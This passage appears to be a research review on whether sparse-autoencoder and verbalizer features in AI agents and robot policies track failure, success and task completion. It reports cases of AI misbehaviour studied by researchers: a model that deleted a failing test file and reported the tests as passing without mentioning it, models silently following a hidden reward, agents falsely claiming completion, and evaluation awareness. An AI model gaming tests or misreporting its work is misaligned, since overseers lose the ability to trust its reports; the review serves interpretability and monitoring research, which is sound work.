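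That label is based on one example. The feature could instead represent the kind of puzzle that small models tend to get wrong, which would make it a difficulty feature. Running the same question with the answer 88 would distinguish the two interpretations.

Averaging also weakens brief signals. If a signal of a mistake appears on only 5 of 500 tokens, it is a hundredth as strong in the average as on those tokens. When a language model compared the two kinds of SAE, it chose the turn-averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it matched them to the correct turn out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

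#### What the features missed

Some behaviors may have no feature in the dictionary. In one of Mythos Preview's training runs, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file. It reported that the five tests were passing but didn't mention the deletion.

A feature for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, but Anthropic found no SAE feature showing that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work. Another tool found signs of such thinking on about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic trusts that tool here and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned a feature for it.

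That tool, the activation verbalizer, is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes a description of it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how to train one. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a text *z*, and a second language model, the reconstructor *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training makes the following error small, on average:

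$$L = \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

This method reconstructs the activation from a paragraph of ordinary language, whereas an SAE uses a few dictionary entries. The method's two models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries of text. By the end of training, their reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Sentences have an advantage over labels for questions about failure because they can be more specific. A feature labeled "failure" might fire on "the last test failed", "this approach probably won't work" and "the grader will notice the deleted file", which describe three different situations.

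One case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how much the wording of an explanation can matter. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The written explanations referred to incorrectness and deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers infer that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not been planning to deceive. Because the model's answer was correct, an alarm for "error" would also have needed to specify what the error was.

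They then used SAE features to check this explanation. The model's own earlier calculation had given a number ending in 91, while the tool had returned one ending in 92. A feature for numbers ending in 91 influenced the answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92. Features are still useful in this approach as a slower way to test ideas that come from reading the text.

#### Can one believe the explanations?

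The explanations often contain false statements. For example, a verbalizer given a text about historical records from Korea may name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

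A failure monitor would depend on statements like "the model expects this attempt to fail". Readers can't check these against the input, as they can with statements about the input.

Editing an explanation and observing how the model's behaviour changes provides indirect evidence. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the explanation captured information the model was using, but that information came from the prompt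 and was not the model's own estimate of how it was doing.

For failure, one could repeat the matched comparison of failed and successful runs, using a judge that reads the verbalizer's explanations instead of measuring a feature's strength. The judge would have to distinguish the runs better than one that reads only the transcripts, since the explanations may just describe a visible error message.

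The Jacobian lens, another tool for reading activations, uses the network's gradients to list words for the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it by sorting activations into clusters and largely discarding the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, the new version more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

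Anthropic's monitoring has also moved beyond single features. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, an automated investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from a set of behavioural tests, and a judge then scored various internal states from 1 to 10. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a score of 6 or more means that the interpretability readings connect the state to a particular choice the model made. Awareness of being evaluated scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts.

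The same scale could apply to "treats the attempt as failing". This would improve on the persist-after-failure observation by giving a rate across many transcripts and requiring a link to behaviour. But a judge infers that link from the readings without changing anything in the model. cheema complains that Anthropic, in reporting the evaluation scores, says very little about how much the awareness changes what the model does.

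In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitors for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text as the basis for monitors in production, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

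## Do robot policies have success and failure features shared across tasks?

It is often hard to tell exactly when a text-based agent's attempt went wrong. This is easier with a simulated robot, because the simulator tracks every object and can record when a gripper misses a cup. Many recent robot policies (the networks that choose a robot's movements) are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. A VLA takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and outputs the next movement. Developers usually start from a language model that also accepts images, then train it further on recorded demonstrations.

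Most of the studies below use two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters and outputs each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 options. π0.5 has a backbone that processes the image and instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, that produces several movements at once. Researchers often test both on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. A policy can attempt each task from many starting positions, and the simulator checks whether each attempt succeeded. Testing for a general failure feature requires these repeated attempts at the same task.

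Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that features are harder to interpret and test in robot policies than in language models. Researchers can't name a feature by the words it promotes, because the output is a movement, and testing an edit means running the whole attempt again. Small errors can also build up from one movement to the next. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's layer 16 activations with reconstructions that explained 99.9% of the variance, its success rate fell from 68% to zero. But π0.5 succeeded at least 95% of the time with reconstructions at every layer they tried.

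### Forecasting failure or recognising the task?

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) tests how early failure can be predicted from a policy's activations. The study ran OpenVLA on ten tasks, from 50 starting positions each. OpenVLA succeeded in 258 of the 500 attempts and reached the 520-step limit in the rest.

A dictionary of 2,048 features was trained on activations from the first layer (layer 0), averaged over the image tokens. Classifiers then predicted the outcome from each feature's average strength over the last 40 steps. On 95 held-out attempts, their AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.80 for raw activations. With only the first 80 steps, it was 0.68.

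A warning is most useful while the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues therefore restored the simulator to various moments in the failed attempts and had OpenVLA continue four times from each, with some randomness in its movements. The share of continuations that succeed roughly estimates value, the chance of success from that moment. They defined the *point of no return* as the first tested moment for which no continuation succeeded from it or from any later tested moment. This point is specific to OpenVLA, since a better policy might still recover from it.

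Before the point of no return, the features had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79), compared with 0.65 for raw activations. The table shows how an alarm with this AUROC would perform.

| Predicted chance of failure that triggers the alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning for those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
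| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Much of this may come from recognising which task the robot is doing. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy, but in only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on the stove. Suppose that a predictor knows only each task's failure rate. The 242 failures and 258 successes form 62,436 pairs. In 41,226 of them the failed attempt belongs to the harder task, and 5,384 pairs come from the same task and count half:

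$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{41{,}226 + 2{,}692}{62{,}436} \approx 0.70$$

This is slightly better than the features' performance in the first 80 steps and about the same as their performance before the point of no return. The comparison is rough because it uses all 500 attempts instead of only the held-out ones. But the tasks involve different objects, so image activations could easily identify the task, and Rogers and colleagues don't report scores within each task.

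The overall score of 0.81 may also partly reflect elapsed time, because each step has its own classifier and most attempts still running at late steps are failures.

### A feature for standing still

Rogers and colleagues also looked for individual features related to the outcome. For each feature, they calculated its highest 40-step average activity in every attempt, then counted the successes among the 30 attempts with the highest values. A vision-language model generated the descriptions in the table from clips in which the feature's activity rose, except for feature 480, which the researchers inspected themselves.

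| Feature | Successes among its top 30 attempts | Tasks in the top 30 | What it seems to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1 | 4 | Robot nearly still beside the object |
| 467 | 1 | 1 | Gripper hovering near a moka pot's handle |
| 850 | 1 | 1 | Open gripper approaching a moka pot |
| 1578 | 28 | 3 | Carrying an object towards a basket |
| 1671 | 26 | 2 | Carrying a can and placing it in a basket |

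The evidence that features 467 and 850 track failure is weak. Their top 30 attempts all come from the task with two moka pots, where 44 of 50 attempts failed. A random pick of 30 of those 50 would include at most one success about 3% of the time, and the researchers had 2,048 features to choose from. The description of feature 850 also predicted its activity on new clips worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42.

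Feature 480 is a better candidate because its top attempts span four tasks. It appears to track stalling, a behaviour typical of failure, rather than the outcome itself. But that description doesn't fit every task. In one, the vision-language model described the robot moving a mug towards an open microwave and classed this as ordinary progress.

OpenVLA's only inputs are the current image and the instruction, so feature 480 can't represent how long the robot has been stuck. It might respond to a gripper next to an object, which also happens briefly in successful attempts. The 40-step average would then give high scores to attempts in which the robot stays there for long, and the information about duration would come from the averaging rather than from the policy.

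The researchers chose and examined these features on the same ten tasks, so they did not test whether the features transfer to a new task. They describe the features as markers of outcomes rather than causes, and did not edit any of the features.

Stalling doesn't accompany failure in every policy. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared VLAs with *world-action models*, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. They counted attempts with very little movement on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two arms. The last column of the table is calculated from the two percentages and treats "barely moving" as a yes-or-no failure signal.

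| Policy | Failures with little movement | Successes with little movement | AUROC of "barely moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (VLA) | 95.3% | 25.1% | 0.85 |
| FastWAM (world-action model) | 99.8% | 25.0% | 0.87 |
| LingBot-VA (world-action model) | 32.9% | 25.0% | 0.54 |

A feature that activates when the robot stands still would look like an excellent failure feature in the first two policies but would be almost useless for predicting failure in the third.

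### Acting on a grasp that never happened

Some robots fail without stalling. The gripper closes without grasping the object, but the arm still moves to the plate and the gripper opens. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) call this *state hallucination* in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, because the robot acts as if the failed step had succeeded.

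They sorted attempts into clean successes, failures with a hallucination, and other failures, such as when the gripper touches the object but it slips. Using dictionaries of 4,096 features, they measured each feature's strength separately in regions of the image, such as the gripper and the target object. They took the highest strength in each attempt and averaged it within each group. If *H*, *C* and *N* are the averages for hallucinated failures, clean successes and other failures, their score for choosing hallucination features simplifies to

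$$2.5H - 1.5C - N$$

A feature with strength 1 in hallucinated failures and 0 elsewhere scores 2.5, while one with strength 1 in both kinds of failure scores 1.5. The search therefore favours features for one kind of failure over features for failure in general.

It also makes "hallucination" a slightly misleading name for the features. A feature that represented the belief "I am holding the bowl" should also be active when the robot really is holding the bowl, and being active in clean successes would lower its score. The chosen features are more likely to track something that differs between hallucinated failures and clean successes, such as an empty closed gripper or a view of the scene that leads to missed grasps. Lee and colleagues found that the policy's attention to the gripper and target object was weaker in hallucinated failures, which would fit the second possibility.

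The success features were most active when the robot completed a step or the whole task. (The next section deals with completion as a concept.)

To suppress hallucinations, Lee and colleagues retrained the policies instead of clamping features. They picked the five combinations of feature and image region that scored highest for hallucination, and the five that scored highest for success. The training kept the dictionary fixed while it lowered the hallucination group's activity on hallucinated failures and raised the success group's activity on clean successes.

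| Policy and benchmark | Attempts with a hallucination | Clean successes | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | 70.0% → 44.0% | 16.0% → 52.0% | 26.0% → 58.0% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40.0% → 22.9% | 39.0% → 52.4% | 41.9% → 54.3% |
| Average | 55.0% → 33.5% | 27.5% → 52.2% | 34.0% → 56.2% |

In 50 attempts with a real robot arm, split between the two policies, clean successes rose by an average of 20 percentage points. About 89% of the behaviour that was correct before retraining stayed correct.

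These are large improvements, but it isn't clear how much they depend on the particular features. Lee and colleagues don't report results for the same retraining with random features, or for ordinary extra training on successful attempts. When they chose features without dividing the image into regions, the hallucination rate was 45.8% instead of 33.5%, so the choice of features seems to matter. Without the part of the training that strengthens success features, the rate was 36.8%, which suggests that most of the reduction came from suppressing the hallucination features.

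In every task, the robot picks something up and puts it somewhere else. The researchers saw similar activity across several of these tasks, but they don't report a test on tasks left out of the selection. The features also track an event within the attempt, not its outcome. Before retraining, OpenVLA hallucinated in 70% of its attempts but both hallucinated and failed in only 60%, so it sometimes missed a grasp and still completed the task.

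### Names that hold on a new task

Robot policies may have few shared features of any kind. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that most features in OpenVLA and π0.5 were memorised, meaning they responded to particular demonstrations. General features, which respond to events such as grasping across many scenes, were rarer but became more common with larger and more varied training data.

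Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute this result partly to Swann and colleagues training their dictionaries on one averaged activation for each moment. Their own method, MIND, trains a dictionary on individual token activations, without using information about outcomes. It then names features from a fixed list of concepts, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next".

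A feature gets a name only if the concept is present on at least 90% of the tokens where it fires. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues chose the names on nine tasks, then tested them on new starting positions and on a tenth task they hadn't used at all. Some names for states and some for decisions still held on the tenth task, but no names for single neurons or random directions did. A named feature can still miss most examples of its concept, because the rule requires it to fire on only 5% of them.

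This is the best evidence in these studies for features shared across tasks, but the features represent movements and physical states rather than failure or success.

These features also affect movement. Ahmed and colleagues clamped them to 1.5 times their maximum while OpenVLA attempted the tenth task. For 12 of 14 movements, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Clamping other features to the same multiple, or adding a random direction, raised that share by at most 8 percentage points.

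In π0.5, the same experiment moved the arm the wrong way. Clamping a feature named for movement along one axis cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, even though the feature accurately predicted that movement. A linear probe trained on labelled movements also pointed the wrong way. Strengthening a feature that reliably predicts failure could likewise make failure less common.

#### From movements to an alarm

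MIND's failure alarm does use outcome labels. For each named feature, it records whether the feature is active, how much it has been active over three recent periods and how often it has switched on or off. A classifier trained on successful and failed attempts turns these numbers into a failure score. The table compares its AUROC with that of a classifier that uses raw activations. (LingBot-VLA is not the world-action model LingBot-VA.)

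| Policy and tasks | Named features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, three sets of ten tasks | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| π0.5, four tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The scores near 1 mostly come from detecting failures that have already begun. In OpenVLA's failed attempts, about 65% of recorded frames come after the failure begins, and the typical alarm sounds 17 to 28 steps after it begins. For LingBot-VLA, Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames, so that the length of an attempt couldn't reveal its result, and the AUROC was much lower. On the real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little failure to detect.

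The OpenVLA scores include attempts at the tenth task, but most of the held-out attempts are at the nine familiar tasks. Ahmed and colleagues don't give a separate detection score for the tenth task, so there is stronger evidence that the names transfer to a new task than that the alarm does.

In one failed attempt to pick up a black bowl, the largest contribution to the alarm, 32% of the total, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame. Another 30% came from the feature for deciding to close the gripper, and no feature for holding the bowl ever became active. Closing the gripper is normal, but here it happened without the steps that should come before and after it, so this failure appeared as ordinary features in an unusual order.

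That may be why the alarm is better at detecting failures than at explaining them. A language model that wrote explanations from the feature record correctly classified only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't cover all the stages needed to tell the failures apart.

#### Features that success depends on

Jin and colleagues found shared features without naming them. They identified key moments in the arm's path, such as a grasp or a release, and looked for features whose strength changed at those moments. Setting one of these features to zero in OpenVLA lowered its success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while zeroing random features resulted in a rate of 68.7%. The drop was nearly the same on the tasks used to select the features and on other tasks in the same set.

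OpenVLA seems to use some of the same features to handle objects in different tasks, but these features may not represent success. In π0.5's action expert, zeroing one of the most active features usually lowered the success rate from 96.4% to nearly zero. This doesn't show that those features represent success, because a robot would also fail at every task if it lost a feature it needed to control its arm.

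### Does predicting the future help?

A policy that predicts what will happen next might be more likely to represent whether it will succeed or fail. Mai and colleagues tested this by sorting the features of seven policies into three groups. Memorised features respond to particular attempts, reactive features to the current situation, and predictive features to future states or actions. They labelled about 45 features per policy by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

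In LingBot-VA, which generates future images before it acts, 53.2% of the active features in the part of the network that generates them were predictive, compared with at most 1.2% in the three VLAs. Some of this difference comes from the comparison itself, since VLAs have no such part to examine.

For each attempt, Mai and colleagues then summarised the activity of the groups and trained classifiers to predict success. They tested these classifiers only on tasks left out of training, a stricter split than in the other three studies of success and failure. Including the predictive features raised the AUROC by 0.112 when they came from the part of the policy that produces actions and by 0.060 when they came from the part that predicts the future, but lowered it by 0.028 when they came from the part that represents the current image.

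These results suggest that features about the future contain some information about success on unfamiliar tasks. They don't show that any single feature does, because the classifiers used totals for whole groups of features. Mai and colleagues report only the changes in AUROC, not the scores themselves, and they call the evidence associative because they didn't edit any features.

### What carries over to text-based agents

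The most useful idea to borrow is probably the point of no return. Researchers can save a coding agent's files and conversation at different moments, then have it continue several times from each. The results would show whether a proposed failure feature becomes active while the agent can still succeed or only once it has little chance. Lee and colleagues' separate group for other failures would also help, because averaging runs where the agent wrongly treats a bug as fixed with runs where it has detected that it is stuck could hide features for either.

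The evidence of transfer between robot tasks applies less well to language agents. All the tasks in a LIBERO set use the same arm, so "gripper closing" means the same thing whether the object is a bowl or a can. Debugging a program and booking a flight share no such movement. A feature's success on a tenth tabletop task may therefore be weak evidence that a feature from coding would work in customer service.

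Text-based agents also usually have their earlier attempts in the conversation, so a feature could represent "this is the third time it has failed", or respond to three error messages that are still in view. OpenVLA has no record of its earlier failures, so researchers can at least rule out that its features are responding to one.

OpenVLA's failures in Rogers and colleagues' study all ran until time was up, which gives a feature for stalling plenty of time to become active. Text-based agents, however, often fail by finishing too soon. A stalling feature would probably miss most of the short failed coding runs that Cho and colleagues found, in which the agent submitted its work.

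## Is there a feature for a finished task?

An agent that submits a broken program has misjudged whether its task is finished, and so has one that keeps editing a program that already works. A completion feature might reveal both mistakes, but "finished" can refer to any of four events:

1. The environment reaches the goal state.
2. The agent represents the goal as met.
3. The agent says that it has finished.
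4. The agent stops.

Each event can happen without the next. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a flight. The airline's system might cancel it but return a timeout error, so the agent doesn't know the job is done. If the system returns a confirmation, the agent might register it but start reading the refund rules without telling the customer. Or it might tell the customer that the flight is cancelled and then send the cancellation request again. Later events can also happen without earlier ones, as when an agent announces a cancellation it never made.

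A completion feature would have to track whether the agent represents the goal as met. This is visible only in the agent's activations, while the environment's records and the agent's output show when the goal is met, what the agent says and when it stops.

### Saying "done" and being done

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between reaching a goal and reporting it. They had 20 models control a simulated household robot in 1,000 short tasks, such as finding or moving an object. The models saw only the robot's camera image and were not told whether an action had worked. They had to end each attempt with a report, which the researchers checked against the simulator.

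Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of attempts, but Doubao both reached it and reported correctly in 37.1% of attempts, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. In 201 of the 399 attempts in which InternVL reached the goal, it used up its steps without ever reporting. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were attempts to move around.

Correct reports came an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the robot reached the goal, depending on the model. These averages exclude attempts where the model reached the goal but never reported it, so they don't show how reliably models notice completion.

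In the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came at zero progress, meaning that the robot had not moved closer to its target or changed any relevant object. Behaviour alone can't show whether the model misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the attempt. A completion feature could, because it should be active only if the model represented the task as finished.

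In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had AI agents handle telecom customer service and end each message with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment. The table gives the share of correct tags.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After completion |
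|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

(The last two rows ignore extra formatting around the tags, which broke the rules for reporting.)

Partway through a task, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 usually named a stage that the task had already passed. GPT-6 Astra made nearly all of its errors after the task was complete, when it reported that the task was unfinished. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly. Excluding tasks that ended with a transfer to a human, these three models almost never reported completion until the customer indicated that the problem was solved. A feature that responds to a customer's thanks would therefore predict their reports quite well, even though the task was complete before the customer gave thanks.

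In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was no closer to its goal. These reports may have meant that the model had nothing left to do, which is a different concept from the goal being met.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent's last message claimed that it had done what the customer wanted. Language models that judged the outcome from the run records could barely distinguish these failures from real successes, with an AUROC of at most 0.65. They gave higher completion scores to runs that ended with confident wording, whether or not the run had succeeded.

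Those closing words could also make a poor feature look good. Suppose that a feature fires on the last message of every successful run and of the 616 false claims, and nowhere else. About 93% of its firings would be on successful runs, and its AUROC across all runs would be

$$1 - \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{616}{1730} \approx 0.82$$

Yet it couldn't distinguish a single false claim from a real success.

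### What a completion feature would have to do

A completion feature has to meet three requirements. First, it should be active once the agent has evidence that the goal is met, even if its output doesn't mention this. InternVL's 201 silent attempts would be a good test, although the model may not have detected completion in some of them.

A feature for a finished task should also be inactive when an agent falsely says "done". However, an agent with good but misleading evidence may represent the task as finished, and the feature should then be active, so fair test cases are false claims that the agent's own record contradicts. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, the measured internet speed was 27.5 Mbps and the task required at least 200, but the model declared the task done anyway. Even there, an active feature could mean that the model had misread the number, so the test needs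 many such runs.

Finally, the feature should do both with the same direction and threshold in tasks that end differently. A coding run may end with a submit command, a customer-service conversation with thanks, and a robot's attempt with a formal report.

These requirements resemble the tests that Ma and colleagues applied to reasoning features, which included rewording the reasoning. For a completion feature, researchers could vary the closing message of the same finished task, making it cheerful or terse, or leaving it out.

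To apply the requirements, a researcher must know at each step whether the goal is met, without relying on what the agent says. A simulator can provide this information for physical tasks. For tasks in which the agent has to find something out, *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) offers a usable definition. Its games have known probabilities, so a researcher can calculate how likely each answer is given what the agent has observed. An answer counts as premature if the agent gives it while the most likely answer has a probability below 0.95. The agent has seen enough at the step where that probability passes 0.95.

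Several simpler features would also be active at the end of most successful runs. In each case below, the task is unfinished, so the simpler feature should be active and a completion feature should be inactive.

| What happens in the unfinished task | Simpler feature that would be active |
|---|---|
| The agent puts a placeholder in the answer box before solving the problem | Final-answer formatting |
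| It writes "finally" or "completed" while describing its plan | Closing words |
| It has been stuck for hundreds of steps | Transcript length |
| A test of some other function passes | A passing test on screen |
| It has no tool for the remaining step | Having nothing left to do |

Formatting and length are serious alternative explanations for a feature that appears to mark a finished task. In the data Nagilla and colleagues used to compare good and bad reasoning, every high-scoring solution had closed its reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-scoring ones. The high-scoring solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453.

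Dictionary features can also reflect the length of a response. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on one activation per reasoning step from a small distilled DeepSeek model. The SAE's feature directions clustered by response length.

A feature for position within the run would be even easier to mistake for completion. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes could partly recover which tenth of a chain of thought a token came from, though less well in long chains. A chain of thought ends wherever the model stops, so the last tenth of a wrong solution gets the same label as the last tenth of a right one. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict how close the model is to stopping.

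### Features labelled as completion or stopping

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue in which language models write most of the labels, has several features whose labels suggest a finished task. One in GPT-2 Small has two labels, the first about finishing a task or project and the second about the word "completed". The words it promotes most include "Completed" and "completion". A Gemma 2B feature is labelled as representing the completion of a task or activity, and its top ten promoted tokens are all forms of "finish". A Llama 3.1 8B feature with a label about progress and completion in projects promotes "completion", "final" and "completed".

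Two other entries show that such labels can mislead. Neuronpedia labels one feature "references to completing a task or reaching a goal", but the feature also promotes "unfinished", which suggests that it represents a family of related words rather than having reached a goal. Another feature's label refers to the completion of tasks or products, but the feature is computed from GPT-2's activations before the first layer. At that point an activation contains only the current token and its position, so the feature can respond to the word "finished" but can't represent the state of a task.

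The features from later layers could still respond to more than words, since a list of promoted tokens doesn't show everything that makes a feature fire. But the entries include no activity from agents' runs, so they provide no evidence on any of the three requirements. As an easy first test, a researcher could run an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B and compare how strongly the feature fires when the agent reaches its goal and when "completed" appears in a list of things still to do.

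Some features affect when a model stops, but they don't necessarily represent completion. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes a feature in DeepSeek R1 labelled "Answer Quickly", and strengthening it shortened the model's thinking. The published example asks for the meaning of life, a task with no clear point of completion. Galichin and colleagues made reasoning 20.5% longer using features for uncertainty and reflection.

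The marker that ends a model's reasoning also doesn't reliably show that the reasoning has ended. When researchers insert it early to save time, the model often keeps reasoning in its answer and then writes the marker again, according to *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026). A feature for the marker would then fire while the model is still reasoning.

Models can also continue reasoning after they have the right answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) argues that they implicitly know when to stop, but that the usual sampling methods hide this. Its evidence is that a different sampling method gives shorter and more accurate reasoning. This makes it more plausible that models have an internal completion signal, but doesn't show where in the model it would be.

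Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, found a stopping signal in small networks trained to copy a sequence a set number of times and then write an end marker. In one type of network, the internal states depended on how many copies remained, regardless of the total requested, which rules out a simple count of elapsed steps. Intervening on this signal made the network stop one copy early in 94.4% of new sequences. However, a correctly trained network always stops after the last copy, so the task can't distinguish a signal for "finished" from one for "stop now".

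The candidates from agents and robots don't meet the requirements either. Claude Mythos Preview's "satisfied" vector was active before a wrong proof, and the robot success features come only from pick-and-place tasks. The Diplomacy feature for `finish_phase` responds to a command, so it would probably be inactive in tasks that end differently.

### The closest evidence

No feature in these papers or catalogue entries has met all three requirements. The study that comes closest, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026), used attention heads instead of a sparse dictionary. It gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of small programming tasks to complete in order, with the code for some of them already written.

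An attention head reads from earlier tokens by comparing a *query*, a vector computed at the current token, with a vector at each earlier token. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the queries of certain heads record which tasks are done and so steer the heads towards the tasks that remain. To test this, they copied queries from one prompt into another.

Suppose the list has three tasks: count the words, check for palindromes and find the longest word. If only the word count is written, the model would normally write the palindrome check next. The researchers replaced its queries with those from a prompt in which the palindrome check was also already written. If the queries record which tasks are done, the model should skip to finding the longest word. It did so about 57% of the time, compared with about 3% when the researchers used random heads. The effect also carried over between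 Python and C++.

This is causal evidence that the model represents some tasks as done, even without closing words. But "done" may mean only that code of the right kind is present. Sen Sharma and colleagues don't report testing a broken palindrome check, or a comment that claims the check is finished when the code is missing. Those tests would show whether a false "done" also triggers the signal. The researchers also supplied the finished code themselves and used only programming tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same signal works in a conversation with a customer.

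Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model works out its progress again from the text as it writes, rather than keeping a running record. This suggests a further test for any completion feature. The feature should become inactive if a researcher deletes the output that shows the goal was met but leaves the agent's "all done" in place.

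## Does changing these features change what agents do?

Most of the evidence about features in agents comes from observing that a feature was active when an agent failed, made progress or reported that it had finished. To find out whether a feature influences the agent, researchers have to change it and see what the agent does next. They have done this with emotions, personality traits and features for risky actions, but hardly at all with features for success, failure or completion.

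### What each intervention can show

Suppose a feature fires when a coding agent's attempts go wrong, and the agent then usually changes its approach. Ablating the feature tests whether it contributes to that change. If the agent now repeats the failing approach, the feature was part of the reason it used to change. If the agent still changes its approach, the same information may reach its decision by another route. The effect can also be partial. When McKenzie and colleagues removed 26 features from Llama-3.3-70B, the model restarted off-topic answers about three quarters as often as before.

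Amplifying the feature tests whether it can cause the behaviour without a real failure. An agent suddenly abandoning an approach that was working would show that it can. For example, clamping the code error feature made Claude 3 Sonnet report a crash in correct code, though only at an unusually high strength.

Adding random directions tests whether an effect is specific to the feature. Suppose an agent gives up in 10% of runs, amplifying the feature raises this to 40%, and adding a random direction of the same length instead raises it to 35%. Most of the increase comes from disturbing the model, and only five percentage points depend on the choice of direction. Other features from the same dictionary are a stricter control, because a model may be less sensitive to random directions that it never uses.

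All three tests are harder to do with agents, because one different action changes the rest of the run, and an agent may act differently on a second attempt even without an edit. Researchers therefore need to save a run at a chosen point and generate many continuations from it, with and without the edit.

### Why a feature that predicts failure may not help to prevent it

A feature may predict failure because it is a consequence of whatever went wrong. In that case, weakening the feature does not fix the underlying problem.

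Adding a direction that accurately reads a signal can be the wrong way to change that signal. Suppose a model stores two quantities, *s* for how badly the task is going and *n* for the length of the transcript, in the activation (*s* + *n*, *n*). A linear probe with direction (1, −1) recovers *s* exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. But adding (1, −1) to the activation gives (*s* + *n* + 1, *n* − 1), which represents the task as going worse by 2 and the transcript as shorter by 1. The direction that changes only *s* is (1, 0), which would be a poor probe because it reads *s* + *n*. An SAE has separate encoder and decoder directions, and researchers usually steer with the decoder direction for this reason.

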